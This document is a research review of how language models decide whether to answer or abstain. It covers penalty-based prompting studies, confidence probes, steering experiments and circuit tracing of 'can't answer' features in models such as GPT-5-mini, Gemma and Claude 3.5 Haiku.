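When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered an additional 62% or so of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by less than 6 percentage points. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction. If it had declined questions at random, the extra answers would have added about 27 points, so it had been declining questions it was less likely to get right.

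GPT-5-mini's choices were still far from perfect. Assuming its answers to the other questions stayed the same, it normally gave 73% of the answers it would have got right and 27% of those it would have got wrong. The hypothetical Model A gave 90% and 10%, while Model B gave 90% of both. Treated as a yes-or-no signal, GPT-5-mini's choices have an AUROC of about 0.73, towards the lower end of the range that Yona and colleagues found in published work. With a penalty of 1, its normal behavior would score slightly below zero, because more than half of the answers it chose to give were wrong.

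Without a rule, o4-mini is 4.6 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it is 1.6 points less accurate when both have to guess. The two models seem to know a similar number of the answers and differ mainly in their willingness to guess. OpenAI's post *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows the same contrast with slightly different figures. But o4-mini abstained too rarely for these results to show whether it could have picked the right questions to decline.

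This is the *Nature* paper's best evidence that a current type of model can have useful confidence and a threshold that instructions can change. However, the instruction lowered the threshold. Raising it with a prompt may be harder, and the paper doesn't report what GPT-5-mini did when instructed to be more careful.

### Models that kept answering

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tried to make GPT-5-mini and nine other models more careful. In their test, RiskEval, they stated a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer and asked the model to report its confidence as a number. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

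As the penalty rose, the models still answered almost everything, and their reported confidence hardly changed. The steady confidence was appropriate, because a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be correct. But the confidence they required before answering should have risen from 50% at a penalty of 1 to 99% at a penalty of 100. Wang and colleagues then told the models to use their reported confidence when deciding whether to answer, and to abstain if it wasn't high enough, but this made almost no difference.

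The researchers also applied the best threshold themselves, discarding every answer whose reported confidence fell below it. They divided each score by one plus the penalty so that scores under different penalties could be compared. The table shows three models' results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more.

| | Average reported confidence | Score from the model's own choices | Score with the threshold applied |
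|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it. GPT-5-nano, for example, reported an average confidence of 51% when it needed more than 90% to justify answering, and only 19% of its decisions were consistent with the confidence it reported.

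The improved scores are weaker evidence that the models' confidence was any good. When most answers lose points, discarding many of them will raise the score, even if they are chosen at random. None of the ten models reached zero on Humanity's Last Exam at these penalties, so they would have scored higher by never answering than by following their reported confidence. GPT-4.1-mini had an average confidence of 91%, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 84 percentage points on average. Even if it had followed its confidence faithfully, it would have answered many questions that it got wrong. The results were somewhat better on GPQA Diamond, where three models scored just above zero.

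*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) had reported similar results for eleven models. None of them abstained on any of 1,273 medical exam questions, even at a penalty of 100, although they got between 6% and 36% wrong. They almost never abstained on GSM8K either. On GPQA, however, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%.

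One of DeepSeek-V3's replies shows that a model can express doubt and still answer. The problem asked for two people's total salary after a rise, and a wrong answer lost 5 points. The model wrote that the problem was ambiguous, that an error would be heavily penalized and that "I don't know" was the safest reply. It then wrote "But if forced to choose...", although nothing in the prompt forced it to, and gave a wrong figure. Mohamadi and colleagues take such cases as a sign that training has made answering a habit that prompts cannot override. They also report that DeepSeek-R1 reasoned similarly in one case and did abstain, so the habit is not absolute.

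### Wording and type of question

GPT-5-mini appears in both the *Nature* paper and RiskEval. On SimpleQA, it declined 63% of the questions without being asked to. On Humanity's Last Exam, its score at high penalties implies it got more than half of the questions wrong. Differences between models in their ability to abstain therefore can't explain the conflict between the studies.

The type of question probably explains part of the difference. SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts, and a model may find nothing that looks like an answer. An exam problem gives it material to reason about, so it nearly always reaches some candidate answer. Mohamadi and colleagues used the same format and wording about penalties for medical and science questions, yet GPT-4o abstained on one set and never on the other.

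The prompts also differed. Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold and told the model to abstain below it. RiskEval stated only the penalty, left the model to work out the threshold and asked it to "Provide your best answer". The version that told models to use their confidence kept that phrase and also omitted the threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues likewise asked for "an answer that maximizes the expected reward". Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was better to be safe than sorry, and it abstained readily on multiple-choice questions.

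Moon measured how much wording matters by putting the same 500 factual questions to 12 checkpoints of four small open models, with three to eight billion parameters each. The table shows how often they abstained on average under different rules, each of which states or implies a threshold of 75%.

| Text added to the question | Abstained |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Kalai and colleagues' rule | 20% |
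| A rule stating the points lost for an error | 24% |
| Two paraphrases of the rule | 35% and 10% |
| The rule and a request to keep the reply short | 9% |
| A request to say "I don't know" if it doesn't know, with no threshold | 55% |
| The rule and a request to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |

Changing the threshold had far less effect than changing the wording. The rule required more abstentions at higher thresholds, but when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, abstentions fell by 0.8 percentage points with the "I abstain" line and by 5.5 points without it. Some models also declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which can't happen if a model applies the thresholds to a fixed confidence. One model did this on 40% of the questions.

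The models' confidence was still somewhat useful. Moon made them answer every question, asked them in a separate chat whether each answer was correct, and used known answers to convert these judgments into probabilities. When Moon kept only the answers with a probability above 50%, 46% of the questions were answered, and 71% of those answers were right. With the "I abstain" line, the models had answered just 7% of the questions, with 82% right, so they had withheld many answers worth giving. Applying the threshold outside the model had a small or uncertain advantage at 75% and 90%, and the advantage depended on having suitable questions with known answers to set the probabilities.

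Moon's results suggest that not every rise in abstention is a response to the stakes, but they may not hold for larger models. The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested under the same rule did abstain more as the threshold rose. Moon tested four of the small models on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, and none abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%.

In other tests with stated stakes, too, the way a prompt offered abstention mattered more than the size of the penalty. Moon cites an experiment called I-CALM, in which models responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions without telling the models, and again an instruction to abstain had more effect than a larger penalty. Its penalties were mild, though. A right answer would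 have earned 4 points, and a wrong one lost 0.5, 1 or 2. Someone who believed that one of four options was correct would expect to gain from a blind guess at the two lower penalties, so answering wasn't necessarily a failure to follow the rule.

### Caution in practical advice

Prompts can also discourage caution without mentioning scores. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.5 six scenarios about companies' use of generative AI. Each scenario described a correlation that didn't justify a causal claim. Some prompts asked for academic scrutiny of the evidence, and others for practical advice.

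To count as cautious, a reply had to say that the evidence was insufficient, name a specific problem such as a missing control group, and suggest how to check further. Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of replies to the academic prompts were cautious, but only 6.7% to 18.3% of replies to the practical ones. Of 200 replies to practical prompts that asked for concrete recommendations or a rationale, one was cautious. When Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their advice "from the perspective of causal relationships", the new replies were cautious in 71.4% to 100% of cases.

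Okumura concludes that a tendency to be helpful suppresses caution that the models can express. In the two-step model, this would mean that a request for advice lowers T without affecting C. But the follow-up request named the issue that the advice had left out, so the replies show only that the models could raise the problem when someone pointed to it. They may not have registered it while giving the advice. The study also concerns evidence in the prompt, whereas a model that fabricates a birthday has no such evidence to reconsider. Finally, the study didn't vary the models' training, so it can't show that training for helpfulness caused the effect.

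### What a failure to abstain could mean

A model that keeps answering when errors are heavily penalized may be poor at monitoring what it recalls. If it is 95% confident in a wrong answer, it follows the rule by giving that answer, even when the penalty for an error is 9. The fault is in its confidence, and a clearer prompt will not correct it. GPT-4.1-mini's reported confidence on Humanity's Last Exam suggests this kind of fault.

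Another model may have low confidence and answer anyway, because post-training has made answering a habit that the instruction doesn't change. GPT-5-nano's results look more like this. The incentive explanation predicts such habits, since a model that was rarely rewarded for abstaining in training may not start abstaining because of one line in a prompt. A stated penalty is also only text, whereas Koriat and Goldsmith's students were playing for money. So even if a prompt fails, changing the rewards in training might still work.

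The model may also fail in between, when it has to turn the penalty into a threshold and compare its confidence with that threshold. Moon cites experiments by Wu and colleagues in which models chose better when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected score in separate steps. For those models, at least part of the problem was combining the steps.

Moon tried to isolate how models compare their confidence with a threshold by supplying the confidence. Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain under a stated threshold. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly). Poor monitoring can't fully explain this, because the models no longer had to judge the answer themselves, although some still gave weight to their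 own judgment.

Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better, with scores of 0.46 and 0.31. But when they judged their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstentions by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points, even with the "I abstain" line. They could partly apply a threshold to a number in the prompt but barely did so with their own confidence. Either that confidence was nearly the same for most answers or it had little influence on whether they abstained. Asking the models how confident they are can't show which explanation is right because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the number a model reports may differ from the confidence that guides its choice.

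## Reading a model's internal state for signs of knowledge

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence without asking it. They can look at the probabilities from which the model picks its words, ask it the same question several times and compare the answers, or train a probe on its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). All three methods can separate many right answers from wrong ones, even in models that fabricate often. They do much worse on wrong answers that a model gives confidently and repeatedly.

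### Three ways to measure confidence

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability the model assigns to the answer's first token. Other measures use the gap between the two most probable tokens, or the lowest probability anywhere in the answer. These take almost no computation, but they mix uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. Even with no uncertainty about who the first American president was, a model may divide its probability between "Washington" and "George".

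Sampling reduces this problem. Researchers ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and check whether the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues' method uses only two answers. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. It is zero if every answer means the same thing and rises as the number of different meanings grows. Sampling can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

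A probe reads the activations at one layer of the model and one token of the text. In its usual form it calculates

p = σ(w · u),

where u is the list of activations and w is a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and the function σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes probes that read the activations before the answer begins from probes that read them after the model has processed the answer. An early reading resembles a feeling of knowing, while a late one can judge a particular answer.

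To train a probe, researchers ask the model questions with known answers, grade its replies and record its activations. An algorithm adjusts the probe's weights until its estimates match the grades as closely as possible, while the model's parameters stay fixed. The researchers then test the probe on questions that were not used in training.

Suppose the probe estimates the probability that each answer in the test is right, giving 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to the three right answers and 0.6 and 0.2 to the two wrong ones. Of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher number in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Dividing all five numbers by ten would ruin the probe's calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on their order.

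### Predicting which questions a model will get right

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) gave influential early evidence that large models have useful signals of what they know. They tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability it gave to "true". They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864.

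When the model was trained only on trivia, its predictions scored 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.62 on school mathematics problems. The predictions did respond sensibly to new information. The model estimated an 18% chance that it could correctly say which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, and a 78% chance after the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

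The training adjusted the whole model, including the part that made the prediction, so it may have created some of the signal rather than revealed what the model already contained. The model may also have learned which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different text. Each model's average prediction was about six percentage points higher on questions that only it could answer than on questions that only the other could. The predictions therefore contained a little information specific to each model.

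Later work supports this caution. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. They found that the model's own activations gave no advantage on standard tests, and suggest that this is because models largely agree on which answers are correct. A sense of which questions are hard could still help a model abstain, but it is different from checking its own memory.

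### Right answers that the model does not give

A probe that picks the right answer from several answers to the same question can't be relying on the question's difficulty. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested this with four models of seven or eight billion parameters. They first found that the signal was strongest at the tokens containing the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, a probe at these tokens had an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.83 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The best method using output probabilities reached 0.75 and 0.79, so reading the activations helped much more with Mistral.

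Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and had the probe choose one. This improved accuracy on all three tasks they tried: trivia, mathematics and interpreting pronouns. In some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. They conclude that a model can encode which answer is right and still give a wrong one.

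The largest gains partly reflect how the researchers grouped the questions. If the model usually gets the questions in a group wrong, almost any other source of information about the answer will improve on its usual choice. But the probe also improved accuracy overall, which the grouping can't explain.

A probe trained on one task seldom did better than output probabilities on another, unless both tasks needed a similar skill. Probes also had trouble identifying questions to which a model kept giving the same wrong answer. Their AUROC on these was only 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers.

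### How much the visible answer reveals

The clues a probe uses may also be visible in a model's output, so the probe's success does not show that the model has hidden knowledge. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten simple features of the answer's text predicted correctness at least as well as probes when models wrote their own answers. It also warns that rough automatic marking of the answers can create a false signal. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), adding activations to features of the question, such as its category, improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points. For obscure questions, it made the predictions slightly worse.

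*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) finds clearer gains from activations on multiple-choice questions. But it points out that a probe looks more useful when it is compared with a weak baseline, and recommends reporting how well errors can be predicted from the output alone, the activations alone, and both together.

Some information does appear only in the activations. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* describes a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges whether a proposed final position is correct. This can't be determined from the proposed position alone. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and a measure based on the model's output scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On paths too long for the model to follow, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54. This is good evidence of unexpressed information, but the task tests reasoning about a prompt,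 not recall of facts.

### Fabrications that look like recall

Even when activations add information, a probe may be detecting something other than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that a model's internal states mainly show whether it is drawing on stored associations. A model may falsely state that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. Cheang and colleagues call this kind of error an associated hallucination. A model asked where the little-known Brenda Johnston was born has almost nothing to draw on and may name a plausible city such as Portland, which they call an unassociated hallucination.

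Researchers asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B to complete 12,293 sentences about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the person's name, so that later tokens could not take information directly from it, and measured how much the probabilities for the next token changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as associated. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

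They then tested how well different measures separated each type of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA.

| Measure | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token before the answer | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
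| Agreement among five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Every measure works well on unassociated errors but not on associated ones. Page views don't depend on the model or its answer, yet they do almost as well as the probes on unassociated errors. Much of what the probes detect may therefore be how familiar the person is. Familiarity usually correlates with correctness, but not when the model has learned a strong false association.

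Associated errors made up only 16% of LLaMA's errors, but their share was higher for the most-viewed people than for the least-viewed. For the least-viewed people, 1% of all answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most-viewed, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Associated errors may therefore be more common in everyday use, if users mostly ask about well-known subjects.

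Cheang and colleagues classed errors as associated when they relied strongly on the person's name, so some of their similarity to true recall is unsurprising. The researchers acknowledge this for their findings about attention. But associated errors also behaved like correct answers when the researchers disturbed the activations at the name and at the last token. A larger limitation is that both models were small and only pretrained, and they only had to complete a sentence. The detection results therefore concern the confidence C and not the threshold T for answering.

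### Errors on facts the model can recall

An associated error may occur because the model never learned the right fact, or because a false association overrides a fact it did learn. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for errors on facts that models had already recalled. They put each question six times to three models with seven to nine billion parameters, and kept the questions that a model answered correctly every time. They then asked those questions again with different instructions.

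The models now got between 3% and 14% of the questions wrong, depending on the model, instructions and question set. Even asking for accuracy could cause an error. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and "meticulously accurate" replies. Steering the models towards true answers corrected 13% to 21% of such errors, compared with 5% to 7% of errors on questions that a model had never answered correctly. This supports the claim that the models contained the facts needed to answer the questions they had previously got right.

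A reward for guessing doesn't easily explain these errors, because a model that has the right answer would do better to give it. One prompt described two students taking a hard test who were told that guessing was better than not answering. On one set of questions, Llama got 13.9% of known answers wrong with this prompt, compared with 11.9% with a prompt that asked for the truth. The prompt about the students also contained deliberate spelling mistakes and a low pass mark, so even this small difference may not be due to the encouragement to guess.

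Simhi and colleagues next measured the models' confidence in their wrong answers, using output probabilities and semantic entropy. They set the cutoff for high confidence where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. The models' confidence was above this cutoff in between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts. These confident errors recurred across prompts more often than a random selection of errors did, so they were more than noise. Methods that abstain when confidence is low missed many of them, while probes did better. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about these errors that the usual confidence measures miss.

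Post-training may make the problem worse. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, an earlier paper by Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), used a prompt that imitated a child asking for help with a school project. When the pretrained Mistral model made errors on facts it knew, about 20% of its wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5. In the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

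### A model that is surprised but does not admit ignorance

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, tested whether a model learns to express uncertainty without post-training. They trained a 318-million-parameter model from scratch, only to predict text in classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early twentieth century. They then gave it the openings of historical accounts and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well.

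Some of the openings described real events, and others described invented ones, such as an order to the general Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire. With 92 openings in each group, average perplexity was 2.39 times as high for invented events as for real ones, and 4.24 times as high when a real event had an invented action attached, as when the poet Su Shi passed the imperial examination and presented the art of flying. Yet the model continued the invented stories as fluently as the real ones. After an opening in which the explorer Zhang Qian presented the art of flying, it wrote that the emperor was greatly pleased.

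During training, the ratio for invented events rose from 1.21 to 1.50. The share of replies to unfamiliar prompts that expressed uncertainty stayed between about 2% and 8%, with no upward trend. The model hedged more often on familiar prompts, in an average of 8.3% of replies, compared with 3.5% on unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the etiquette of classical texts, in which a minister may call himself foolish and ignorant before giving a detailed answer. Words of doubt in a model's output are therefore not evidence that it has detected a gap in its knowledge.

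The evidence that surprise grows during training is weak, because the researchers tracked it on only three openings per group. Even at the end, the difference between real and invented events in this set was not statistically significant, and one of the three real events was more surprising than its invented counterpart. The difference across the larger set of 92 is much better established, but it was measured at only one stage of training. The researchers also tested seven English and Japanese models. Invented history was not more surprising to the two smallest Japanese models, and none of the seven expressed significantly more uncertainty about unfamiliar questions. Some of those comparisons used only five questions per group.

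Surprise also doesn't show that the model knows a statement is false. Phrases from the real accounts sometimes appeared many times in the training text, while the researchers found no mention of a campaign against the Arabs, so the model may only have registered an unusual combination of words. A false statement built on a common association, like the one about Obama and Chicago, might cause little surprise. Perplexity here also measures the model's surprise at an opening that someone else wrote, not its confidence in its own continuation.

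### Information a model contains and information it uses

A probe learns from answers that researchers have already marked as right or wrong, so it can find a pattern linked to correctness even if nothing in the model responds to that pattern. A high AUROC therefore shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but not that this information affects whether the model answers.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out that a model's late activations must encode the choice between refusing and fabricating, because they produce it. The model has no such need to represent whether its answer is correct. A probe that predicts refusals may therefore detect only a decision the model has already made, not any knowledge that it lacks the answer.

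The incentive explanation is most plausible for unassociated fabrications and others on which a model's confidence is low. One of Cheang and colleagues' detectors caught 87% of unassociated errors while wrongly flagging about 8% of correct answers. A model that acted on such a signal could avoid most of these errors while refusing few questions it would have answered correctly. When the researchers trained LLaMA to refuse questions that had produced unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of this kind. But it also refused 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly, so it used the signal less well than the detector did.

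The monitoring explanation better fits associated fabrications and confident errors on facts the model can recall. These resemble students' confident wrong answers to the misleading questions in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment. The same kind of detector caught only 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers, so a model that abstained whenever it was flagged would withhold many correct answers. After training on unassociated errors, LLaMA refused 28% of new associated ones, about the same as its refusal rate for correct answers. Training it directly on associated errors led it to refuse just 33%.

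Both explanations can account for fabrications where a probe finds a good signal of whether the model knows the answer, but the model answers anyway. The probe can't show whether the model's threshold for answering is too low or the signal has no effect on its choice to answer. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change the signal inside the model and see whether it abstains more or less often.

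## Changing a model's internal signals

Experiments that alter activations show that internal signals of ignorance affect how models behave. But in the two models studied most closely, the signal that controls abstention does not reliably predict whether the answer is right.

### Steering and circuit tracing

To steer a model, researchers write a pattern of activations as a list of numbers, d, and add it to the activations, x, while the model processes a question:

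x_new = x + αd

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α weakens the pattern. The question and the parameters stay the same, so any systematic change in the replies comes from the addition.

One way to find d is to average the activations on each of two groups of questions and subtract one average from the other. Another is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a collection of thousands or millions. Many features have a recognizable meaning because they are active only on text about a certain subject or of a certain kind.

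Circuit tracing maps how features affect one another. Researchers build an approximate copy of the model out of features and draw a graph of which ones strengthened or weakened others on a particular prompt. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so they alter the same features in the original and check whether its output changes as predicted.

Interventions can also give misleading results. Adding a large pattern may push the activations far outside their normal range and disrupt the model whatever the pattern means, so careful experiments also add random patterns of the same size for comparison. A pattern added at high strength may also have effects that it never has at its usual strength. Removing a pattern is a better test of whether the model normally relies on it.

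### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for features that separate names a model has facts about from names it doesn't. They asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with two and nine billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they left out the names in between.

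Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The best of them separated known from unknown names for all four kinds of name. In the smaller model, a known-name feature was active on the film title "12 Angry Men", while an unknown-name feature was active on the invented title "20 Angry Men". The unknown-name features were also more often active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

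The researchers then altered these features in the chat version of the smaller model and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. Without these changes, it refused some of them. Strengthening the unknown-name feature raised refusals to almost 100% for every kind of name, and even made the model decline to say where the basketball star LeBron James was born. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model fabricate an answer. For example, the model originally declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, an invented player, but gave August 1, 1994 after the feature was strengthened.

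The additions were about twice as large as the activations, so these results alone are weak evidence of how the model normally works. In a more informative experiment, Ferrando and colleagues changed the parameters so that no layer could produce the unknown-name pattern. Refusals fell sharply, so the chat model seems to rely on the pattern when it declines to answer. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B.

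The researchers had found the features in the base model, before any training as an assistant. To reduce fabrication, Google later trained the chat version on examples of refusals. Post-training appears to have connected refusal to a signal that pretraining had already produced. This fits the incentive explanation well, since the base model had useful information about what it didn't know but no training that made abstaining worthwhile.

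The unknown-name feature may do more than mark a name as unfamiliar, though. To answer a question about a film, the model has to use attention, the mechanism that carries information between words, to move facts from the film's title to the place where it writes the answer. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced attention to the name, even when the name was known. A steered model might therefore refuse because it registers the name as unfamiliar or because the intervention has stopped it from retrieving the fact, and the refusal rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

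The features also slightly affected the model's reports about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew a particular player or film, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature on known names moved its answers towards "no".

A model can recognize a name without having the fact that a question asks for. In an older Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a different feature that predicted whether an answer would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73. The feature was also active in ordinary text about undisclosed or unexplained matters, such as a shooting "for reasons unknown". Its AUROC is near the bottom of the range that Yona and colleagues collected, so it would be a weak guide to when to abstain.

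### A default of not answering

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used circuit tracing to study what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, answers a question. Their approximate copy of the model contained 30 million features. They got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

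The name Michael Batkin is unfamiliar to Haiku. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and replied that it could not find a definitive record of him. Both responses came from the same parameters, and only the prompt format differed.

The graph for the second prompt suggests how the assistant avoided fabricating:

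1. Features that are active in any conversation with the assistant switch on a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology.
2. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. If the name is familiar, as with the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress both groups, and the model gives its answer.

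The model declined to answer the Batkin question because nothing suppressed its "can't answer" features. To test this explanation, the researchers strengthened the known-answer features on that question, and the model named a seemingly random sport. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), reports that the model quite consistently chose chess. When the researchers weakened the known-answer features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

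Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, although the graph suggested it might. The interventions that did work had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take both results as signs that they have found only part of the mechanism.

This assistant declines by default and answers only when something overrides that default. That doesn't fit the simplest picture of a model with a threshold near zero, which would answer unless something stopped it. Anthropic places the role of incentives earlier, in pretraining, which always requires a guess at the next word. Later training has to counteract the resulting habit of guessing. On this view, a fabrication by the assistant can mean that this later safeguard has failed.

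### A familiar name without the fact

The safeguard failed when the researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but Karpathy did not co-write it, so the model made up only the attribution. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study.

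The known-answer features were inactive on the Batson question. Switching them on made the model fabricate, and stronger interventions had a larger effect. On the Karpathy question, several of these features were already active, though less than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model refused.

This looks like a monitoring failure, because recognizing Karpathy's name was enough to weaken the default, whether or not the model could recall any of his papers. In the two-step model, confidence C rose for a reason unrelated to the fact in question. Cheang and colleagues' associated errors are similar, since strong associations with a person's name made those errors hard to distinguish from correct answers.

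Lindsey and colleagues doubt that this mechanism means the model knows what it knows. The mechanism distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but beyond that the model may only be making a plausible guess about what it is likely to know. They expect that more advanced models may have better mechanisms.

A defender of the incentive explanation could reply that training produced this crude check. If developers mostly rewarded refusals about obscure people, checking the name would earn most of the reward, and training would put little pressure on the model to check whether it recalls the particular fact. Penalizing false claims about famous people might then teach it to do so. The study can't test this, because it examined one finished model without changing its training.

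Features linked to abstention can also respond to things other than ignorance. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Isaac Kauvar told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. Without that instruction, or when told it was a graduate student, it correctly gave 3√3.

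The graph suggests that the word "preschool" activated features for young children and then for playing a child, which in turn strengthened "I don't know". A feature for hard problems also contributed. It was inactive for the square root of 25, which the model answered while playing the preschooler, and strengthening it there made a refusal more likely. So the model's "I don't know" depended partly on what its character would know. This result comes from a single graph, and Anthropic asks readers to treat it like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting. Still, it means that a rise in abstention doesn't prove that the model has detected a gap in its knowledge, even if the rise starts with an internal feature.

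### Confidence before and after the option to abstain

The studies of names tested whether a model recognizes a subject. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead measured a model's confidence in each answer and tested whether that confidence controls when the model abstains. Their experiment had four phases. They turned SimpleQA into multiple-choice questions with one right answer and three wrong ones, and tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and Qwen 80B.

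In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four answers. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability of the option it chose, after rescaling the probabilities to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. On that set, GPT-4o's confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. Because the models could not abstain in this phase, the option to abstain could not have influenced these measurements.

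The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 56.6%. Its confidence from the first phase predicted these choices about ten times as strongly as the difficulty of the question, its topic or how easy it was to find relevant text on Wikipedia. The estimated threshold of about 77% comes from this phase.

But GPT-4o's abstentions weren't very selective. It got 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer right, only about five percentage points more than when it had to answer everything. If its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on these questions too, and the scores for right and wrong answers each followed a bell curve, abstaining on the same number of questions, least confident first, would have raised accuracy to about 94%. So either its confidence separated right from wrong less well on the main questions,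 or its choices followed that confidence only loosely. In the researchers' statistical model, confidence explained only a modest part of the variation in abstention, which supports the second possibility.

In the third phase, which needs access to activations, the researchers steered Gemma. In the fourth, they told each model to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Higher thresholds led to more abstentions, and confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions the models declined. For GPT-4o, confidence and the threshold affected abstention about equally.

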